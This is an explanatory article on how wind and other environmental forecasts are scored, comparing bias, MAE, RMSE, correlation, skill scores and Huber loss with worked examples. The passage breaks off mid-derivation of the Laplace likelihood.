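# Error measures for wind and other environmental forecasts: which ones mislead, and why

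## How forecast errors are turned into a single number

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened. Forecasters of wind speed, wave height or river flow do it to see whether their forecasts are improving, to find out what is going wrong, and to choose between rival systems. *Forecast verification*, an online guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), still lists looking at forecasts and observations side by side among the best methods. This is practical for a few days at one site, but hourly forecasts for a thousand stations produce nearly nine million pairs of values a year, so almost everyone working at that scale relies on a summary number. Several such numbers are in common use, and they can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders.

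### Errors and their averages

A point forecast is a single predicted value for one place and time, with no statement of uncertainty. Its error is the forecast minus the observation, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Some authors subtract the forecast from the observation instead, so the sign convention behind a published figure is worth checking. The table gives six hours of wind speeds at one site, in metres per second (m/s).

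| Hour | Observed | Forecast | Error | Size of error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 42 | 40 | −2 | 6 | 12 |

The forecast has the peak in the right hour but 3 m/s too low. Write f for a forecast, o for the matching observation, n for the number of pairs and Σ for the sum over all pairs. The bias is the average error with the signs kept:

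bias = (1/n) Σ (f − o) = −2/6 = −0.33 m/s

Bias is the average error, so errors of opposite sign cancel and a useless forecast can have a small bias. *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, by Messner, Pinson and colleagues, gives two artificial examples. One forecast has almost no relation to the observations, yet its bias is only 0.01. The other follows every rise and fall exactly but is always 0.2 too low. The second forecast is better, because anyone who knows the bias can add 0.2 and get a perfect forecast.

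To stop the cancelling, one can drop the signs or square the errors. Dropping the signs gives the mean absolute error (MAE), and squaring gives the mean squared error (MSE):

MAE = (1/n) Σ |f − o| = 6/6 = 1.0 m/s

MSE = (1/n) Σ (f − o)² = 12/6 = 2.0 m²/s²

Squared metres per second are hard to picture, so most people report the square root, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the wind speed and here is √2 = 1.41 m/s. As Hodson (2022) points out in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, taking the root never changes which forecast ranks first.

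The RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors have the same size, according to EUMeTrain's training page for forecasters, *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*. The gap between the MAE of 1.0 and the RMSE of 1.41 comes mostly from the missed peak, which supplies half of the total absolute error and three quarters of the total squared error. The extra weight RMSE gives to large errors can reverse a ranking. A second forecast that is wrong by exactly 1.2 m/s in every hour has an MAE and RMSE of 1.2, so it is worse than the forecast in the table on MAE but better on RMSE.

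### Correlation and skill

Correlation, in the form due to Karl Pearson, measures how closely forecasts and observations rise and fall together. Let s(f) and s(o) be the standard deviations of the forecasts and of the observations, that is, their typical distance from their own means:

r = (1/n) Σ (f − mean f)(o − mean o) / [s(f) × s(o)]

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. In the example, the average product in the numerator is 3.67, the standard deviations are 1.37 and 2.71, and r is 0.985, which looks close to perfect for a forecast that missed the day's one strong wind by a quarter. Adding a constant to every forecast, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves r unchanged, so a high correlation is evidence of good timing but of very little else. Doubling the six forecasts to 10, 12, 12, 16, 18 and 12 m/s keeps r at 0.985 but raises the RMSE from 1.41 to 6.35.

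None of these figures shows whether the forecast was hard to make. An RMSE of 1.41 m/s might be poor in a steady trade wind and excellent on a gusty coast. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, make this point for forecasting in general: the size of an error depends heavily on how variable and how predictable the series is, so raw errors from different datasets are not comparable. The usual partial remedy is a skill score, which sets the forecast against a reference forecast that takes no expertise to produce. Common references are climatology, meaning the long-term average, and persistence, meaning the last observed value carried forward. For any measure the score is

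skill = (forecast's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score)

A perfect forecast has an error of zero, so for error measures the formula shrinks to

skill = 1 − (forecast's error / reference's error)

A skill of 1 means no error, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and negative values mean that the reference did better. If the reference is the mean of the six observations, 7 m/s, for every hour, the reference's MSE is 7.33 and the forecast's skill is 1 − 2.0/7.33 = 0.73. Hydrologists call this score, which uses the MSE as the measure and the observed mean as the reference, the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency. With the RMSE in place of the MSE, the same forecast has a skill of only 0.48 against the same reference. The choice of reference can change the result as much as the choice of measure, so a skill score means little unless its author names both.

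### What the mean squared error consists of

Bias, spread and correlation look like separate measures, but the MSE contains all of them. The derivation takes two steps. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, the variance being the squared standard deviation. Applied to the errors, this gives

MSE = bias² + variance of (f − o)

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is r × s(f) × s(o). Hence

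MSE = bias² + s(f)² + s(o)² − 2 r s(f) s(o)

For the six hours, the terms are 0.11 + 1.89 + 7.33 − 7.33, which add up to 2.0, as they should. (The two 7.33s are equal by coincidence.) The sum is exact only if you divide by n when calculating the variances. Many spreadsheets and statistics packages divide by n − 1 by default, which makes the total visibly wrong with so few hours.

Since the two variances and the covariance term partly offset each other, this form is awkward to interpret. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, regroup it into parts that are never negative, building on a related breakdown that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1988:

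MSE = bias² + [s(f) − s(o)]² + 2 s(f) s(o) (1 − r)

The middle part is the penalty for a wrong spread, and the last part is the penalty for imperfect correlation. In the example, bias contributes 0.11, spread 1.78 and correlation 0.11. Almost nine tenths of the squared error therefore arises because the forecasts vary only half as much as the wind did and are too high in light winds and too low in strong ones. Readers could not detect this from the bias of −0.33 or the correlation of 0.985. They could not detect it from the RMSE alone either, because quite different mixtures of the three parts can add up to 2.0.

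The regrouped formula also explains how a forecasting model can improve on one measure without improving on another. In *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity and track neural networks during training on eight standard datasets, none of them chosen for a link with weather. In every case the correlation levelled off while the MSE was still falling. They attribute this to the fact that training can lower the MSE by adjusting the mean and spread of the predictions without changing the correlation.

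### What is special about wind

The same arithmetic applies to temperature, but wind adds complications. The first is that wind speeds cannot fall below zero and have a long tail of rare strong winds. *Beta-Generalized Lindley Distribution* (2025) uses a wind record from 2010 to 2020, with 96,432 values at each measuring height, and the median speed is below the mean at every height. The six hours above are skewed in the same way, with a median of 6 m/s and a mean of 7 m/s. Statisticians who turn weather-model output into probabilities therefore tend to use the symmetrical bell curve for temperature and a right-skewed distribution for wind, as *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) explains.

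The skew matters for a point forecast because the mean and median of the likely speeds differ, and the forecaster can issue only one of them. The errors are also lopsided because wind speed can't be negative. When the observed wind is 1 m/s, a forecast can be at most 1 m/s too low but can be too high by any amount.

Wind direction is measured on a circle, so a forecast of 350 degrees and an observation of 10 degrees are 20 degrees apart, although plain subtraction gives 340. If d is the plain difference, the correct size of the error is the smaller of |d| and 360 − |d|. *WaveHiTS* (2025), a study of wind direction in Inner Mongolia, uses this rule in its MAE. Software does not necessarily apply it by default, and users of the Python package scores have to switch it on (*Angular data*). Even with the rule applied, later calculations can mislead. *WaveHiTS* also divides the MAE by the mean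 observed direction to get a relative error, which is hard to defend because an error of 10 degrees would come to 50% for winds around 20 degrees and 3% for winds around 340, though both are northerly.

One way around the problem is to treat wind as an arrow whose length represents its speed, and to measure the distance between the tips of the forecast and observed arrows. *Score definitions and requirements*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), makes the root-mean-square of that distance mandatory for wind, along with the bias of the speed. If forecast and observation are both 10 m/s but 20 degrees apart, the speed error is zero and the vector error is about 3.5 m/s. At 2 m/s, the same 20 degrees produce a vector error of only 0.7 m/s, which seems right because the direction of a faint breeze rarely matters.

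The last complication is that many users of wind forecasts care about electricity. The 5-megawatt (MW) reference turbine described by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) starts generating at 3 m/s, reaches full power at 11.4 m/s and shuts down at 25 m/s. Its output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed between 3 and 11.4 m/s, then stays flat until shutdown. *Zhinv* (2026), which reconstructs wind fields from sparse measurements and converts them to power with the same kind of curve, therefore warns that errors in speed do not produce proportional errors in power.

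The six hours show how much errors in wind speed and errors in power can differ. If power rises exactly with the cube of wind speed until it reaches 5 MW at 11.4 m/s, the three errors of 1 m/s, in hours 1, 3 and 4, become 0.21, 0.31 and 0.73 MW. The missed peak, 9 m/s forecast against 12 observed, becomes a shortfall of 2.54 MW, half the turbine's capacity, and its share of the total squared error rises from 75% to 91%. Had the forecast been 15 m/s, equally wrong in speed, the power error would have been zero. The error is larger still near the shutdown speed, where a forecast of 24 m/s and an observation of 26 m/s differ by the turbine's whole output.

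The power curve can bias a power forecast even when the speed forecast is unbiased. Close to full power, wind stronger than forecast adds no power but weaker wind reduces it, so forecasts of high output tend to be too high on average. At the bottom of the curve the effect is reversed, and forecasts of low output tend to be too low. *Uncertainty of short-term Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) reports both tendencies. How forecasts rank by speed error is therefore weak evidence of how they rank by power error.

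### Where forecasters disagree

An experiment by Messner and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters for real forecasts. They took one set of wind forecasts for an Australian wind farm and fitted three models to convert them into power. The models differed only in the error they were fitted to minimise: squared error, absolute error, or a lopsided error that penalises forecasts above the observation more than those below it. Over 6,789 test hours, the first two models had the same MSE, but the absolute-error model had a lower MAE, at 13.5% of capacity compared with 14.3%. The lopsided model had the worst MSE and MAE of the three, but the best score on the lopsided measure.

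Hodson traces the debate over whether the MAE or the RMSE should be the default back more than two centuries, and thinks the question is badly put because the answer depends on how the errors are distributed. Messner and colleagues would ask instead what an error costs the user, and they find almost no case in wind power where the cost grows with the square of the error. Mayer and Yang hold that a forecast should ultimately be judged by the measure its maker was trying to optimize, which is hard to do when comparing forecasts made with different aims.

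People also disagree about how to score forecasts of extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do better when the scores covered only the occasions on which a record fell, but the AI models generally did better under scores that also count false alarms. JWGFVR cautions that the RMSE may encourage conservative forecasting, and the narrow spread of the six forecasts above is an example. There is also no agreement on what to divide an error by when some sites are windier than others, since percentage errors become unusable in calm conditions, or on whether to compute one score from the pooled data of a thousand stations or average a thousand separate scores.

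## The case for the mean absolute error, and the problem of large errors

People who report an RMSE of 2 m/s often read it as the typical size of an error. Cort Willmott, a geographer at the University of Delaware, has argued against that reading for much of two decades. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square error (RMSE)*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) argue that the RMSE is not an average error, because it depends on the average size of the errors, how much those sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. The MAE depends only on the average size, so they consider it the more natural measure and want all comparisons of average error in physical units to use it.

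Willmott, Matsuura and Robeson (2009), in *Ambiguities inherent in sums-of-squares-based error statistics*, make the same criticism of other statistics based on sums of squares, including the standard deviation. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017), in *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, advise scientists to stop reporting the RMSE as an average error.

### How far the RMSE can exceed the MAE

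The argument is easiest to follow with very small sets of errors. Chai and Draxler (2014), who defend the RMSE in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, describe sets of four errors that Willmott and Matsuura made up. Every set had an MAE of 2.0, but the RMSE ranged from 2.0 to 4.0. The sets below behave in the same way.

| Sizes of the four errors (m/s) | MAE | Variance of the sizes | RMSE |
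|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.65 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 12 | 4.00 |

An exact formula links the columns. The rule that split the MSE into bias² plus the variance of the errors also works for the sizes of the errors, with the signs dropped, and gives

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of |f − o|

In the bottom row, the squared RMSE (16) is the sum of the squared MAE (4) and the variance of the absolute errors (12). Because a variance cannot be negative, the RMSE is never smaller than the MAE. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract about ocean forecasts, says the RMSE is more sensitive than the MAE to a few outliers entirely because of the variance term.

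There is an upper limit as well. Squaring the sum of the error sizes produces every squared error plus the products of all pairs of different errors, and none of those products is negative. The sum of the squares is therefore at most the square of the sum:

Σ (f − o)² ≤ (Σ |f − o|)² = n² × MAE²

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the upper half of

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

The RMSE reaches the upper limit only if one forecast is wrong and the rest are perfect, as in the bottom row, where the limit is √4 × 2 = 4. The MAE and RMSE can also move in opposite directions. If a new model changes the errors from 2, 2, 2 and 2 m/s to 0, 0, 0 and 7 m/s, the MAE falls from 2 to 1.75 m/s and the RMSE rises from 2 to 3.5 m/s.

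The claim about sample size is the weakest part of Willmott's case. For a year of hourly forecasts, the upper limit on the RMSE is about 94 times the MAE, but a higher limit does not mean a higher RMSE. Chai and Draxler drew random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and computed the RMSE of five sets at each sample size. With four errors in a set, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48. With 100 it ranged from 1.00 to 1.05, and with 100,000 it was 1.00 every time.

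The 2017 article has a better version of the point, that large regions and long periods are more likely to contain outliers. Suppose that one forecast in a hundred, at random, is wrong by 20 m/s and the rest by 1 m/s. About 90% of ten-hour samples then contain no large error and have an RMSE of exactly 1 m/s, while a sample of 10,000 hours has an RMSE of about 2.2 m/s. The MAE rises only from 1 to about 1.2 m/s. An RMSE from a short trial can therefore make a forecast look better than it is if large errors are rare.

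### The rainfall test and Armstrong's advice

To show the problem in real data, Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura used five years of monthly rainfall totals from stations across South America. They estimated each station's total from those of the surrounding stations in the same month, then compared the estimate with the recorded total. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, but the gap between them varied among stations and was larger at some near the equator, where rainfall tends to be heavier and more variable. They conclude that the RMSE overestimates average error by inconsistent amounts, and that policymakers who rely on the RMSEs in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change probably underestimate the accuracy of climate models.

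The test is good evidence that no fixed factor converts an RMSE into an MAE, but not that the MAE is the better measure, since anyone who says the RMSE "overestimates" has already assumed that the MAE is correct. Chai and Draxler reply that the argument works just as well in reverse, because sets of errors with the same RMSE can have different MAEs. Errors of 4, 4, 4 and 4 and errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8 both have an RMSE of 4, but their MAEs are 4 and 2. Chai and Draxler also reject the 2009 paper's claim that squared measures violate the triangle inequality, a basic requirement for a distance. Summarising a climate model's errors differently doesn't make the model more accurate, so the warning to policymakers applies only to those who took the RMSE for an average error, though that may be a common mistake.

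Willmott's group also quotes J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, who told practitioners, "Do not use Root Mean Square Error". The quotation omits part of the principle in Armstrong (2001), *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, which is to avoid the RMSE "for comparisons across series", although Armstrong's closing checklist omits those words too.

Armstrong's evidence comes from a forecasting competition with 1,001 time series, mostly from business and economics. One analyst declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE, but a re-examination traced that result to large errors in five of the series. Armstrong and Fred Collopy also tested whether each measure ranks methods consistently, by ranking 11 forecasting methods on one small batch of series and again on other batches, then correlating the rankings. The average correlation was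 0.2 for the RMSE, so a method's rank on one batch was a poor guide to its rank on another. It was 0.5 for the mean absolute percentage error and 0.7 for a count of how often each method beat a naive forecast.

This is serious evidence against averaging squared errors over series with very different scales, but much weaker evidence for using the MAE at a single wind farm, where all the errors have the same unit and a similar scale. Armstrong and Collopy also did not include the plain MAE among the six measures they tested for consistency. Because the MAE is in the units of the series, series with large numbers would dominate an average of MAEs too, though less severely than an average of squared errors.

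### Dividing the MAE into parts

Squared error is attractive in practice partly because the MSE splits exactly into terms for bias, spread and correlation. Robeson and Willmott (2023) think this has helped to keep squared measures in use. In *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, they propose a three-part split of the MAE as an alternative.

They first fit a straight line to the forecasts plotted against the observations. Each absolute error then gets three weights. The weight for bias is the size of the overall bias, which is the same for every error. For what they call proportionality error, they shift the line to remove the bias, and the weight is the distance between the shifted line and a perfect forecast of that observation. The weight for unsystematic error is the distance between the forecast and the original fitted line. They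 divide each absolute error in proportion to its three weights, then average each part over all forecasts.

For the six hours of wind speeds used earlier, the MAE of 1.0 m/s divides into 0.15 for bias, 0.74 for proportionality and 0.11 for unsystematic error. Proportionality is the largest part, which agrees with the earlier split of the MSE, where forecasts that varied too little accounted for almost nine tenths of the squared error. However, the actual bias was 0.33 m/s, more than double the part the method assigns to it. Robeson and Willmott acknowledge that making the three parts add up to the MAE shrinks the bias part, and they suggest reporting the bias separately.

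Their example is a tree-ring reconstruction of the yearly flow of the Upper Colorado River. Its MAE was 2.12 billion cubic metres against a mean flow of 18.53 billion, and proportionality error made up 34% of the MAE, mainly because the reconstruction was too low in years of high flow. A statistical correction reduced that share to 19%, but the MAE fell only to 2.05 billion, so someone who looked only at the MAE would have concluded that the correction had achieved almost nothing.

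### A missed storm and a faulty sensor

The case for the MAE is strongest when a few errors are far larger than the rest. Suppose that 99 of 100 hourly forecasts are wrong by 1 m/s and the other by 20 m/s. The MAE is 119/100 = 1.19 m/s, and the median absolute error is 1 m/s. The squared errors add up to 99 + 400 = 499, so the RMSE is √4.99 = 2.23 m/s, more than twice the error in 99 of the hours and about a ninth of the error in the other. The one large error makes up 80% of the sum of squared errors but only 17% of the sum of absolute errors.

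Whether 80% is too much depends on what happened in that hour. If the forecast was 6 m/s and a gale of 26 m/s arrived, it may have shut down every turbine on the site, and the user may care about that hour more than the other 99 together. In its training material, the Developmental Testbed Center (2018) recommends squared error to people who want to penalise large errors, but warns that it is sensitive to outliers. Armstrong advises against outlier-sensitive measures but makes an exception where the outliers are the main interest.

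If the wind was really 6 m/s and the anemometer recorded 26, the forecast was excellent and most of the squared total comes from the instrument's error. Large observation errors do occur. Mielke, Berry and colleagues (1996), in *Artificial Skill and Validation in Meteorological Forecasting*, give the example of tropical storms at night, when forecasters may have only infrared satellite images. If strong wind shear separates the upper part of a storm from the circulation below, the lower part is nearly invisible in these images, and by morning the estimated winds can be as much as 15 m/s too high.

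The distinction matters even more when comparing forecasts. The table compares two forecasts of the same 100 hours. Forecast A is normally 1 m/s too high, and forecast B 1.5 m/s too high. In the first row, a storm arrives that A underestimates by 20 m/s, while B is too high by its usual 1.5 m/s. In the second row, there is no storm, but the sensor reads 20 m/s too high for one hour.

| One unusual hour | MAE of A | MAE of B | RMSE of A | RMSE of B |
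|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm that only A misses | 1.19 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 1.50 |
| Faulty reading | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.38 |

In the storm case, forecast A has the better MAE although it missed the only dangerous hour, and forecast B has the better RMSE. This result is the best argument against relying on MAE alone where storms matter. In the case of the faulty reading, A is rightly better on both measures, because the same false value enters both forecasts' scores. JWGFVR notes more generally that flawed observations can still give a good idea of which of several forecasts is best.

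The gap between the two forecasts' squared errors in the faulty hour grows with the size of the fault, and once the sensor reads more than 125 m/s too high, B has a lower RMSE than A. A missing-value code of 999 left in the data would be enough. The gap between their absolute errors in that hour can never exceed 0.5 m/s, the difference between the forecasts, so no single bad reading can reverse the ranking by MAE in this example.

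The MAE is still an average, and a bad enough value can distort any average, even without squaring. Armstrong recalls a 1986 study for the US Congress which estimated that the richest 0.5% of families held 35% of wealth. One heavily weighted respondent's wealth had been recorded as $200 million instead of $2 million, and correcting that entry reduced the share to 27%.

Squared error harshly penalises false alarms, even when accepting them is worthwhile to avoid missing a dangerous event. JWGFVR gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed event can be so costly that forecasting fog too often is justified.

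Mielke and colleagues tested how different amounts of bad data affect the fitting of models, not the scoring of finished forecasts. Using 3,958 records of Atlantic tropical storms, they fitted equations to predict intensity a day ahead, once by minimising absolute errors and once by minimising squared errors, and then tested the equations on fresh samples. With the original records, the squared-error equations did slightly better at every sample size up to 160, even though the test used absolute errors. When they added a small number of moderately extreme records, the absolute-error equations did better. They advise against fitting such equations at all when there are many severely extreme records. They put the extreme values in the predictors and left the outcomes near the median, so the result is only indirect evidence about faulty wind observations.

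These findings fit the practical advice. *Recommendations on the verification of local weather forecasts* (Nurmi, 2003), a report for ECMWF's member weather services, prefers the MAE for small datasets that may contain outliers. It includes the MAE in the minimum set of scores that every service should compute, and the MSE only in the fuller set. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* recommends the MAE for real-time work, where bad observations are likely, but adds that the RMSE may be preferable for a large, quality-controlled dataset if large errors are important.

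The same abstract suggests showing both measures by plotting the MAE on one axis and the standard deviation of the error sizes on the other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the point's distance from the origin is the RMSE. For the 100 hours with one error of 20 m/s, the point lies at (1.19, 1.89), 2.23 from the origin. Wind-power researchers often report the MAE and RMSE side by side, and *Portability of short term wind power forecasting* lists both among the most commonly used measures.

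### Deleting large errors or limiting their weight

The obvious remedy for a faulty reading is to delete it. Chai and Draxler think it might be justifiable to leave out outliers that are "several orders larger" than the other values, especially in a small sample. If they mean orders of magnitude and the typical error is 1 m/s, their rule applies only to errors of at least hundreds of metres per second. It would not remove any error caused by real wind, but it would also keep the sensor reading that was 20 m/s too high.

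A stricter rule, such as deleting every error more than three standard deviations from the mean, would remove the error of 20 m/s, but it would do so whether the cause was a broken sensor or a gale. In the storm example, the rule would delete the one hour that forecast A got badly wrong. Forecast A's RMSE would fall from 2.23 to 1.0, and it would score better than the forecast that predicted the storm.

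The decision therefore has to rest on evidence about the observation, such as readings just before and after it or at nearby stations, not on the size of the error. Nurmi recommends scatter plots and time-series plots, which can reveal outliers in both the forecasts and the observations. Anyone who deletes an hour should delete it for every forecast in the comparison.

Armstrong uses a spoof study to warn against deleting inconvenient data. A fictional analyst modelled the sales of "caribou chips" in 31 countries, dropped three outliers, chose eight predictors from a possible 30, and obtained an adjusted R² of 0.85, so the equation appeared to explain 85% of the variation in sales. All the data came from a table of random numbers. Choosing the predictors after seeing the data probably accounts for much of the apparent fit, but dropping the three outliers can only have improved it.

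The median absolute error avoids the need to decide which values are faulty. Up to 49 of the 100 hours could contain errors of any size, and the median would stay at 1 m/s as long as the other 51 errors were all 1 m/s. But it would also be the same for a forecast that missed 49 storms and for one that missed none. It describes an ordinary hour reasonably well, but it should not be the only measure for anyone exposed to bad hours. Despite its resistance to outliers, the median absolute percentage error gave less consistent rankings than the mean version in Armstrong and Collopy's test, with an average correlation between batches of 0.4 rather than 0.5. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the largest errors before averaging, is a compromise, but it too can remove errors from storms as well as from sensor faults.

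The Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, keeps every error but limits the weight of large ones. For an error e and a threshold a that the user chooses, it is

e²/2 if |e| ≤ a

a|e| − a²/2 if |e| > a

For errors no larger than the threshold a, the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Beyond that, each further metre per second of error adds the same amount, a, to the loss. The two formulas agree at |e| = a, so the loss doesn't jump there.

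*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) explains why Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted Huber loss. The Bureau asked its forecasters for a single maximum temperature without specifying whether it wanted the mean, the median or something else. A team there wanted a measure that reflected the general public's reactions. The team preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, because people hardly notice an error of 1°C. It also preferred an error of 9°C and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, because an error of 9°C is hardly more embarrassing than one of 8°C.

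| Measure | Five errors of 1°C (preferred) | Four perfect, one error of 4°C | One error of 9°C, one perfect (preferred) | Errors of 8°C and 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| MSE | 1.0 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Mean Huber loss, a = 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

The MAE conflicts with the first preference and the MSE with the second, while the Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C is consistent with both. Taggart acknowledges that the evidence for the public's views was anecdotal. The Bureau has since also used the Huber loss for hourly wind speeds, with a threshold chosen for wind.

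The choice of threshold can decide which forecast scores better. With a threshold of 3 m/s, the single 20 m/s error in the 100 hours makes up 53% of the total loss, compared with 17% under absolute error and 80% under squared error. When only forecast A misses the storm, this threshold gives A a score of 1.05 and B a score of 1.13, so A is slightly better. A threshold of 4 m/s raises A's score to 1.22 and leaves B's at 1.13, so B is better. Neither threshold is obviously wrong for wind. The score is also hard to explain to a user, because it is neither an average error in metres per second nor an average squared error.

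The Huber loss also affects which forecast a forecaster should issue. Taggart shows that the best forecast under it, the Huber mean, lies between the median and the mean of the likely values and does not depend on the far tails. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a 6 m/s wind and a 10% chance of a 26 m/s gale. The median is 6 m/s, the mean is 8 m/s, and the Huber mean with a threshold of 3 m/s is 6.3 m/s. If the possible gale were 36 m/s, the mean would rise to 9 m/s, but the Huber mean would stay at 6.3 m/s.

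## The case for squared error, and for letting the error distribution decide

Some researchers took Willmott's papers as a reason to report only the MAE. Chai and Draxler wrote their 2014 note to argue against dropping the RMSE. Their main claim is that the RMSE is the better measure when errors are unbiased and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Hodson goes further and derives the right measure from whatever distribution the errors follow.

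### What an RMSE reveals about normal errors

The mean and standard deviation σ fully determine a normal distribution. If normally distributed errors are unbiased, their mean is zero and the RMSE of a large sample is close to σ, so the RMSE alone describes the whole distribution. An RMSE of 2 m/s then implies that about 68% of errors are smaller than 2 m/s in magnitude, about 95% are smaller than 4 m/s, and only one in 370 is larger than 6 m/s.

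Chai and Draxler's evidence is the simulation described earlier, which used sets of 4 to 1,000,000 errors. All five sets of 100 errors had an RMSE within 5% of the true σ of 1, and Chai and Draxler conclude that 100 or more errors are enough to reconstruct the distribution closely. Five sets are too few to support the 5% figure. The RMSE of n normal errors has a standard error of about σ/√(2n), or 7% of σ for 100 errors, so nearly half of such samples would miss σ by more than 5%. For 95% of samples to come within 5%, each would need about 770 errors.

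One pair of values in their results must be a mistake. The fourth set of four errors has an RMSE of 1.02 and an MAE of 1.16, although an RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE. The large samples are unaffected, and in those the MAE settles at 0.80. To see why, average the size of a normal error over all possible values, doubling the positive half because the negative half contributes the same amount:

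mean |e| = 2 ∫₀^∞ e × [1/(σ√(2π))] × exp(−e²/2σ²) de

The integral of e × exp(−e²/2σ²) from zero to infinity is σ², which leaves

mean |e| = 2σ²/(σ√(2π)) = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

If the errors are known to be normal and unbiased, multiplying the MAE by √(π/2), about 1.25, gives an estimate of σ. For the five sets of 100 errors, these estimates range from 0.98 to 1.03, compared with 1.00 to 1.05 for the RMSE. The MAE did better here by chance, since the RMSE is slightly more precise in the long run, but the simulation gives no reason to prefer the RMSE.

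If two rival forecasts both have unbiased normal errors, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE for both, so the two measures rank them in the same order. The choice of measure therefore matters least under the condition that Chai and Draxler set for preferring the RMSE. They make a similar point when they write that the interpretation of the RMSE is not critical when researchers compare variants of one model, because the error distributions are similar, but that differences in distribution become more important when the models are different.

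One of their own examples also suggests that environmental errors are often not normal. In an earlier study, Chai and other colleagues compared modelled nitrogen dioxide with satellite measurements, and the ratio of RMSE to MAE ranged from 1.63 to 2.29. Normal errors would give a ratio of about 1.25, and bias would only lower it.

### Distances and slopes

Willmott's group had objected that squared measures break the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. In their example, the distance from point a to point c is 4, from a to b is 2, and from b to c is 3. These distances obey the rule because 4 is less than 2 + 3, but their squares break it because 16 is more than 4 + 9.

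Chai and Draxler reply that the example applies to the MSE, not the RMSE. If we treat each series of n values as a point in n-dimensional space, the straight-line distance between two series is √n times the RMSE. Straight-line distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, so the RMSE does too. The MAE also satisfies it, but the MSE does not.

The rule can be used to bound a forecast's error against the true wind. If a forecast has an RMSE of 2 m/s against an anemometer, and the anemometer has an RMSE of 0.5 m/s against the true wind, then the forecast's RMSE against the true wind must be between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s. Adding the two MSEs doesn't give an upper bound, because they sum to 4.25 m²/s² but the MSE against the true wind could be as high as 6.25 m²/s².

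Chai and Draxler also argue that squared errors can be easier to use in calculations than absolute errors. The slope of the squared error e² is 2e, which shrinks smoothly to zero as the error does. The slope of |e| is undefined at zero, where it jumps from −1 to +1, and this can make it difficult to calculate how the total error responds to a small change in a model's settings. Data assimilation, which combines a model's estimate of the atmosphere with new observations, often works by minimising a sum of squared errors, and they say that penalising large errors in this way is very effective.

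That is a good reason to use squared error when building a forecast, but a weak one when judging it, because scoring doesn't require calculating slopes. Building a forecast with absolute error is also feasible, as Messner and colleagues showed by fitting an absolute-error model to wind power.

Chai and Draxler also argue that the RMSE is usually better at revealing differences between models, because giving more weight to large errors makes the scores vary more. But scores can also vary more because they are noisier, so the differences matter only if they reappear in new data.

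Chai and Draxler's conclusion is milder than these arguments suggest. They "do not contend that the RMSE is superior", a disclaimer that was missing from their preprint four months earlier. They recommend a combination of measures that includes both the RMSE and the MAE. For errors that are not normally distributed, they would also report the mean, variance, skewness and flatness. With only four or ten errors, they would rather list the errors themselves.

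### Deriving the measure from the error distribution

Hodson, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, complains that neither side explained why either measure works. He starts with Bayes' theorem. The probability of a model, given the observations, is proportional to its probability beforehand times its likelihood, which is the probability of those observations if the model is right. If all models are equally probable beforehand, the one with the highest likelihood is the most probable given the observations.

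Calculating a likelihood requires an assumption about the errors. Suppose that they are normal, independent of one another and equally spread at all times. The probability density of a single error e is

p(e) = [1/(σ√(2π))] × exp(−e²/2σ²)

Because the errors are independent, the likelihood L of the whole series is the product of n such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which model comes first:

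log L = −n log σ − (n/2) log(2π) − (1/2σ²) Σ e²

For a given σ, the first two terms are the same for every model. The third is the sum of squared errors with a minus sign, so the model with the lowest MSE has the highest likelihood.

The same steps lead to the MAE if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal curve. With b as the measure of spread,

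p(e) = (1/2b) × exp(−|e|/b)

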